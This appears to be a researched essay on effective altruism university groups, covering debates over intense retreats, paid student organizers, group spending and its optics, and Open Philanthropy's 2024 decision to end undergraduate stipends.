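One commenter defended a certain amount of pressure, arguing that many people can settle into either doing normal things or taking ideas seriously, and often need a push to move from the first to the second, for which they are later grateful. The commenter admitted that some people end up with beliefs that only their social circle holds in place. The commenter thought this was bad, but said that those people might still do useful work and that it wasn't obvious healthy reasoning should always come first. In saying so, the commenter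 conceded most of what Banerjee alleged. The defense also assumes that the people applying the pressure are right about what they are pushing others toward.

### McCurdy's reply and the rationality workshops

In the comments on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, McCurdy apologized to Banerjee, who had attended one of CEA's events, and agreed that retreats could go very well or very badly. She disagreed that they worked mainly by disabling people's judgment. She argued that most people never set aside time to think about big ideas and what to do about them, and that a retreat gives them that time and shows them others who have acted. Her own first retreats were intense, and she often felt that she didn't belong. She thought that was bad but didn't regret going. It helped to have another community to go back to, where people could challenge the ideas, and she recommended this to everyone.

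*About going to a hub*, a post for students thinking of spending a summer in the San Francisco Bay Area, similarly advises them to stay close to friends and family outside EA and to keep track of which claims they have only heard and which they have thought through. This is sensible, but it leaves most of the work to the newcomer. Another commenter on Banerjee's post suggested that organizers behave like philosophy lecturers, who make sure that students understand the arguments on both sides and don't much mind which side they take.

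A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops, said CFAR deliberately used the same intensity as the student retreats to make people open to changing their minds. The commenter had always thought this risky, but said the workshops taught people how to think better and never pressed a conclusion on them, even though many of the staff were extremely worried about existential risk. Hearing that student retreats used such an atmosphere to promote a cause made the commenter much less willing to see the university programme continue.

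CFAR's record is mixed. It announced a focus on AI safety in December 2016, around the time of *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)*. When it returned in 2025 with four-and-a-half-day workshops, a former employee warned in the comments on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that participants are vulnerable when they rethink their lives in an isolated place among instructors of higher status. The former employee said that some staff had put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, though for more than 95% of participants this hadn't seemed to be a problem. Anna Salamon, who led the relaunch, denied that CFAR had neglected basic standards of care but accepted that it had sometimes damaged how groups reason. So teaching methods is safer than teaching conclusions, but it still carries some risk.

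### Levin changes his mind

On 24 August 2023, twenty days after *University EA Groups Need Fixing* appeared, Levin withdrew the case for more retreats. Levin now thought groups should mainly help people learn a lot and become excellent at things the world needs, which meant having pleasant places on campus to work and talk. The success of Harvard's AI safety student group had contributed to this view, as had Banerjee, who had linked to Levin's post unfavourably. Levin saw "some merit" in that criticism in a comment, but went further in the note at the top of the post, saying Banerjee was right about the part retreats played in the groups' problems.

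Levin's other reasons were practical. Retreats cost more than the original post had allowed for, and they should have a specific audience and purpose. Levin gave the example of a trip to Washington for people early in their careers who were interested in AI policy and had never spent time there. Levin no longer considered general bonding a good enough reason to hold a retreat. Levin still thought groups should consider these more focused events, depending on their needs and capacity, but wanted to call them workshops.

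Others already wanted a new name for retreats. In May 2022, Rockwell worried in *Should we call them something other than retreats?* that the word suggested luxury, religion and perhaps a cult, and complained that friends assumed a retreat was a holiday. One reply put retreats near the extreme end of the things in EA that "seem culty", another said everyone was overthinking it, and a third pointed out that companies have retreats too. One person favored "summit" because it would make students take themselves more seriously and plan more ambitiously. A name chosen for that reason would improve the movement's image but add to the pressure that Banerjee later described. No single term has become standard, and the EA Forum's *Workshops / Retreats / Summits* topic page now uses all three.

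CEA still funds retreats and advises groups to spend less on the venue and more effort on making it cosy, to make sure that nobody feels alone, and to decide beforehand what the event is for (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2024). It describes casual retreats meant for friendship, others built around a goal such as career planning, and "unconferences", where attendees propose and lead the sessions. An unconference ought to give doubters more room than a programme that builds up to a careers workshop, though a newcomer would need confidence to lead a session arguing that everyone else there is wrong. Giving attendees a free afternoon and well-argued criticism to read might help doubters more.

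## Paid organizers and heavy spending

The University Organizer Fellowship paid students well above the usual campus wage. When it opened in 2022, Open Philanthropy offered American undergraduates $45,000–80,000 a year for full-time work, prorated for part-time work. Most of the grants went to people working 15 hours a week or less. If a full-time year is 2,000 hours, the rate was $22.50–40 an hour, or about $10,000–18,000 for 15 hours a week over 30 weeks. One commenter on Banerjee's post remembered campus jobs at Haverford College, near Philadelphia, paying $9–10 an hour.

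Groups could also apply for expenses, commonly $2,000–40,000 a year. About 60% of the organizers evaluated by August 2022 had received an offer. Between 2022 and April 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.9 million for fellows at more than 100 places, from Harvard to Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. That averages roughly $50,000 a place, enough to pay three or four part-time organizers for one year. The individual rates were generous, but few groups can have had a large paid staff.

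### Zabel's case for higher pay

Zabel defended the rates in the post published with Bergal that August. Organizers, Zabel argued, had to learn hard subjects well enough to discuss them with very bright students, manage people their own age and run big events, usually without a manager and while finishing a degree. Anyone who could do all that had other options, and Zabel had heard many stories of low pay discouraging promising people.

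The rest of the argument was about value. In Open Philanthropy's research some groups had done far better than others, even among the top universities, and Zabel took this as a sign that moderately better organizers could make a big difference. Suppose that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour made a very strong group five percentage points more likely, where the alternative was a median group with perhaps less than half as many strong members. Zabel was "pretty confident" that this would be worth the money. For 450 hours a year, the sum is:

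($35 − $20) × 450 = $6,750

$6,750 ÷ 0.05 = $135,000 for each additional very strong group

If a very strong group produces eight HEAs in a year and a median group produces four, each extra one costs about $34,000. The cost rises to about $100,000 if two thirds of them would have become HEAs anyway, CEA's rough guess for its newer groups. CEA's calculations implied that a recruit was worth about $8 million. Even if only one in ten were worth that much and the rest nothing, the raise would be worth several times its cost.

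The case for higher pay therefore depends almost entirely on the five percentage points, for which Zabel offered no direct evidence. Universities differ in their students and the age of their groups as well as their organizers, and higher pay doesn't necessarily attract better organizers. If the raise increased the chance of a strong group by only half a percentage point, each additional recruit would cost about $1 million. Zabel also set aside other risks, including bad publicity and applicants who cared more about the money than the goals. If these drove good students away, the raise could make a strong group less likely. Zabel called the higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years, but described no comparison group that could have shown whether it worked.

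### Lewars asks for the numbers

The argument over figures had already started in April, when Lewars (2022) asked CEA and FTX's grantmakers in *FTX/CEA* to publish the rough calculations behind their recent spending. Several students had told Lewars, on condition of anonymity, that they felt something between anxiety and scorn about the money their groups received. One said they had told CEA that their group needed nothing, but CEA gave it $5,000 anyway and told them to spend it on dinners. McCurdy replied that CEA had never sent money to a group that hadn't asked for it, but that someone might have encouraged a group to ask for more.

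McCurdy said that companies such as Facebook, McKinsey and Goldman Sachs spent about $1 million a year at each university where they recruited. CEA believed the value of the careers it could influence would justify spending at least as much as McKinsey. But it planned to spend only about $1.5 million on university groups in 2022, across some 75 campuses. That is about $20,000 per campus, a fiftieth of the corporate figure. Lewars had feared a budget of up to $50 million a year, a figure from the Campus Centre plans CEA had just handed over.

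McKinsey was a poor comparison even for this modest sum. Two commenters couldn't find a source for the $1 million figure, though another thought it was, if anything, too low, given the size of the companies' recruiting teams. More importantly, as one commenter objected, CEA was spending charitable money that could have gone to something like the programmes GiveWell recommends. McKinsey's budget suggests that campus recruiting works for McKinsey, which can offer recruits high salaries.

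Peter Wildeford, of the research group Rethink Priorities, tried to answer the question about dinners directly. Wildeford assumed that 10% of the people a group approached would be open to EA, that 10% of those would look into it, and that 20% of those would become committed. Someone who gives away $24,000 a year for about six years is worth roughly $126,000 in donations, after discounting at 4%. The value of approaching one person is then:

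0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × $126,000 ≈ $252

Wildeford estimated that a dinner introducing ten new people to EA would be worth about $2,500, which would make $5,000 for a series of dinners look reasonable, but admitted that the inputs were "pretty much made up". The estimate also assumes that the guests are strangers, whereas many people at a group's dinners are already members. Members are easier to persuade than strangers, but many of them are already convinced.

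A commenter pointed out that a recruit's value is only the upper limit on what a funder should pay. Someone might value an internet connection at $50,000 a year but would be foolish to pay that much for one. If a recruit is worth $1 million and a group can find one for $100,000, a funder that pays the full million gives up nine others. Wildeford agreed in principle, but said that the movement had too few recruiting projects to use up its money, so it was simpler to fund everything above a certain standard. His answer was fair while money was plentiful, but FTX collapsed seven months later.

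The most useful suggestion in the thread was for funders to run an experiment. They could choose 30 to 40 universities, give a random half of them professional organizers in the autumn of 2022 and the other half a year later, and compare the results. Someone replied that it is always easier to say that other people should do such things. That is true, but the funders were about to pay for organizers anyway, and a year's delay at 15 or 20 universities would have been a small sacrifice to learn what effect the organizers had.

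### Appearances

The best-known post on spending, *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (Rosenfeld, 2022), came from someone who supported most of it. Rosenfeld recalled early meet-ups where members shared a discomfort about eating in expensive restaurants, whereas groups now paid for weekly restaurant dinners. Rosenfeld thought this kind of spending was probably worth the money, but was defending it more often than answering the standard objections to EA. Committed members also complained, as did a sympathetic student who might otherwise have been more involved. Because EA tells people how little money it takes to save a life, it needs to justify flying students across the Atlantic.

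The most popular reply described the opposite reaction. When the commenter first encountered EA, they were bothered by its reluctance to spend on retreats and student groups even though the calculations seemed to favour it, and they wondered whether members took their own ideas seriously. Another commenter, who did some hiring, heard more candidates ask why pay wasn't higher than why it was so high. Job applicants may be poor judges of whether high pay looks excessive, since they stand to benefit from it, but the first reply did show that frugality can also put people off.

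Harvard's organizers asked participants in their spring retreat to rate anonymously, from 1 to 10, how uncomfortable the spending made them. The 18 answers averaged 3.1, and the most common was 1. One person gave a 9 but also praised the arrangements and suggested daily COVID tests, which would have cost more, so that person may have read the scale backwards. Nobody mentioned money in response to the general questions. The organizers acknowledged that they had surveyed only people who had accepted a free retreat. The survey is decent evidence that the spending didn't upset those who attended, but Rosenfeld was mainly worried about students who would never have come.

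In May 2022, MacAskill argued for "judicious ambition" in *EA and the current funding situation*. He recalled CEA's first office, in the basement of an Oxford estate agent's, where lunch was always baguettes and hummus and he had lent the organization his life savings of £7,000 to pay its staff. He accepted that frugality had been a useful sign of sincerity because it is hard to fake, and that luxury is poorly received on campuses. But he thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little than by wasting money.

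MacAskill gave the example of a $200 place on an introductory retreat. If it has more than a one in 500,000 chance of inspiring someone to earn and give away $100 million, the expected donations exceed the cost. He thought the real chance was far higher and cited several successes, most famously FTX, which would go bankrupt in November 2022. He added that groups should still choose a cheaper option if it worked as well. Almost any expense could pass this test. A $20,000 retreat place needs only a one in 5,000 chance, and nobody can tell whether a given retreat offers that.

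### Money and belief

Rosenfeld also worried that money would affect what people believed. A first-year student might read a free book about EA and discover that anyone who starts a longtermist group can get a wage, conference flights and trips abroad. That student would have little reason to look for flaws in longtermism. Rosenfeld had met several organizers who weren't convinced of longtermism but were drawn to it by the money, and had heard people discuss, perhaps jokingly, whether to pretend to be in EA for a free trip.

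A commenter on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* described a slower version of the same process. Organizers who expect better funding for promoting AI safety may come to believe in it without noticing the change, because it's uncomfortable to promote something one doubts. If many of them later took jobs in the movement, they would bring the bias with them. This seems plausible to me only to the extent that the pay was unusually high, and it was at least twice the going rate.

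MacAskill shared the concern, although he guessed that excessive deference to clever people did more damage. He suggested having more funders, among other remedies, so that someone with an unpopular idea could try elsewhere. University groups soon had fewer funders to try, because that August the EA Infrastructure Fund published *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding*, which directed organizers who wanted pay to Open Philanthropy's new fellowship.

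### Opportunists

Others worried about people who had never believed in EA. CitizenTen (2022), in *The vultures are circling*, reported that people online were telling each other to fake interest in a cause to get a grant, and that some had set up chat servers to share ways to game applications. CitizenTen still opposed stricter funding and loyalty tests, and wanted funders to keep backing young people. When asked for evidence, CitizenTen conceded that the claims were hearsay and that the problem was not yet common.

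A later forum post on grift made a more ambitious argument. It said that in large companies, managers who care only about their own advancement tend to beat those who care about the company, and protect themselves by controlling what their superiors hear. A movement with a lot of money could go the same way until almost everyone in it was a grifter. Commenters doubted this, saying that applicants had to show results to get more money and that funders were rejecting plenty of sincere people. One commenter added that many grifters start out honest and begin to shade the truth when their projects fail. For a student whose group is disappointing, that seems a more likely risk than being a scheming outsider from the start.

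As a former Columbia student argued in a comment on Banerjee's post, a company that overpays can at least measure performance and dismiss people, but a college club can't do either very well. Another commenter replied that the jobs weren't advertised and that organizers had to apply and be interviewed. CEA also withheld part of its stipends until the end of the semester to check that organizers had met its requirements. These precautions should deter people who want money without doing the work, but they are less useful against organizers who do the work and say the right things without caring much about either.

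### Did the money buy more work?

Banerjee wrote that he had received "an outrageous amount of money" to lead Columbia's group and that it hadn't made him take the role more seriously. He suspected the same was true of other organizers, most of whom came from wealthy families. Students ran other clubs without pay, and he was sure the campus newspaper would attack the group if it found out about the money. He wanted to reserve the money for students who needed it. Failing that, he wanted funders to look at the fellowship's exit survey, then cut pay to perhaps $15 an hour if it had helped somewhat, or end it if it had hardly helped.

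Another organizer had the opposite experience. Before the grant, running the group felt like a distraction from more important things, and the organizer rushed the work and felt guilty about the time it took. Afterwards the guilt went away and the hours at least doubled. The organizer also disputed that paying students was strange, since environmental clubs and larger Christian groups on the same campus did it too. Other commenters mentioned student union officers in Britain and Australia, but those officers often work full-time representing the whole student body, so they aren't a close comparison for someone running a discussion group.

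The best argument for pay is that some students can't afford to volunteer. McCurdy had worked part-time jobs at college, and being paid to run her group let her spend that time on it instead. She opted out of the pay in her last semester, when she no longer needed the money. She sympathized with Banerjee's proposal but said need was hard to track, and CEA had made its stipends opt-in as a partial solution. A commenter later suggested paying students who already received need-based financial aid, at no more than the normal campus wage. This would have met most objections on both sides, but funders don't seem to have tried it.

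Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the exit survey in full. The closest thing is a short summary of surveys of funded organizers in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, December 2024). On average, organizers said that stipends had increased their motivation, hours and effectiveness. The effect was "not enormous, but it was substantive", and some said they couldn't have organized without the money. Organizers also reported that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they avoided mentioning the stipends for fear of that reaction.

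Rose gave no figures, not even the number of respondents, and stipend recipients have an obvious reason to say the stipend helps. Still, the summary counts against Banerjee's guess that pay made little difference to the hours organizers worked, and supports his guess about how pay looked. Under his own rule, the result meant the wage should be lower.

### The end of undergraduate pay

Open Philanthropy was by then paying American undergraduates less than before, typically $21–27 an hour, or about $9,500–12,000 for 450 hours. Rose announced that it would now stop paying undergraduate organizers. After 31 December 2024, it accepted no new applications from EA groups, which had to apply to CEA instead, and no new stipend applications from undergraduates running groups of any kind. It still paid for food, retreats and other expenses at AI safety groups. Graduate students who ran such groups could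 still get a stipend, because Rose thought that paying them was less unusual and that their time was worth more.

Rose called the decision difficult and said it reflected no loss of faith in student groups. Rose's main reason was that organizers already had to explain unconventional ideas and shouldn't have to defend their wages as well. Rose cited the post by Rosenfeld, who had since joined Open Philanthropy.

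Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, thought it was a mistake to drop stipends in order to look frugal. He argued that if the stipends were cost-effective, dropping them wasted money, and organizers would now have to explain why a club devoted to cost-effectiveness had compromised on it. Another commenter replied that a bad reputation also does harm, especially to a group that needs to attract people. The same commenter pointed out that paid organizers doing more work doesn't show that the extra work was worth the wage. Open Philanthropy had measured whether paid organizers did more work, but Rose's summary includes no measure of whether that work was worth the wage.

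EA groups now depended on CEA's Group Support Funding for their expenses. In *Important announcement for groups*, CEA warned that it would pay out nothing until 1 August 2025. It expected this to affect mainly universities with terms starting around then, in countries such as Australia and Brazil. AI safety groups moved to Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship that summer. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) promised each group an initial $500, and more once its organizers had drafted a budget with a mentor. Only selected graduate students could get a stipend. Little had changed a year later, when Ogar (2026), in *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students*, listed stipends for graduate students and funding for expenses ranging from computing to pizza.

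The wider argument about money has since returned, because many people at the AI company Anthropic have become rich and intend to give to EA causes. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* resumed the 2022 debate that FTX's collapse had cut off. In *Maybe this will sound impolite*, a forum member responded to forecasts of $37–100 billion in new philanthropy by quoting CitizenTen's warning about vultures and asking whether it was wise to announce such sums so publicly.
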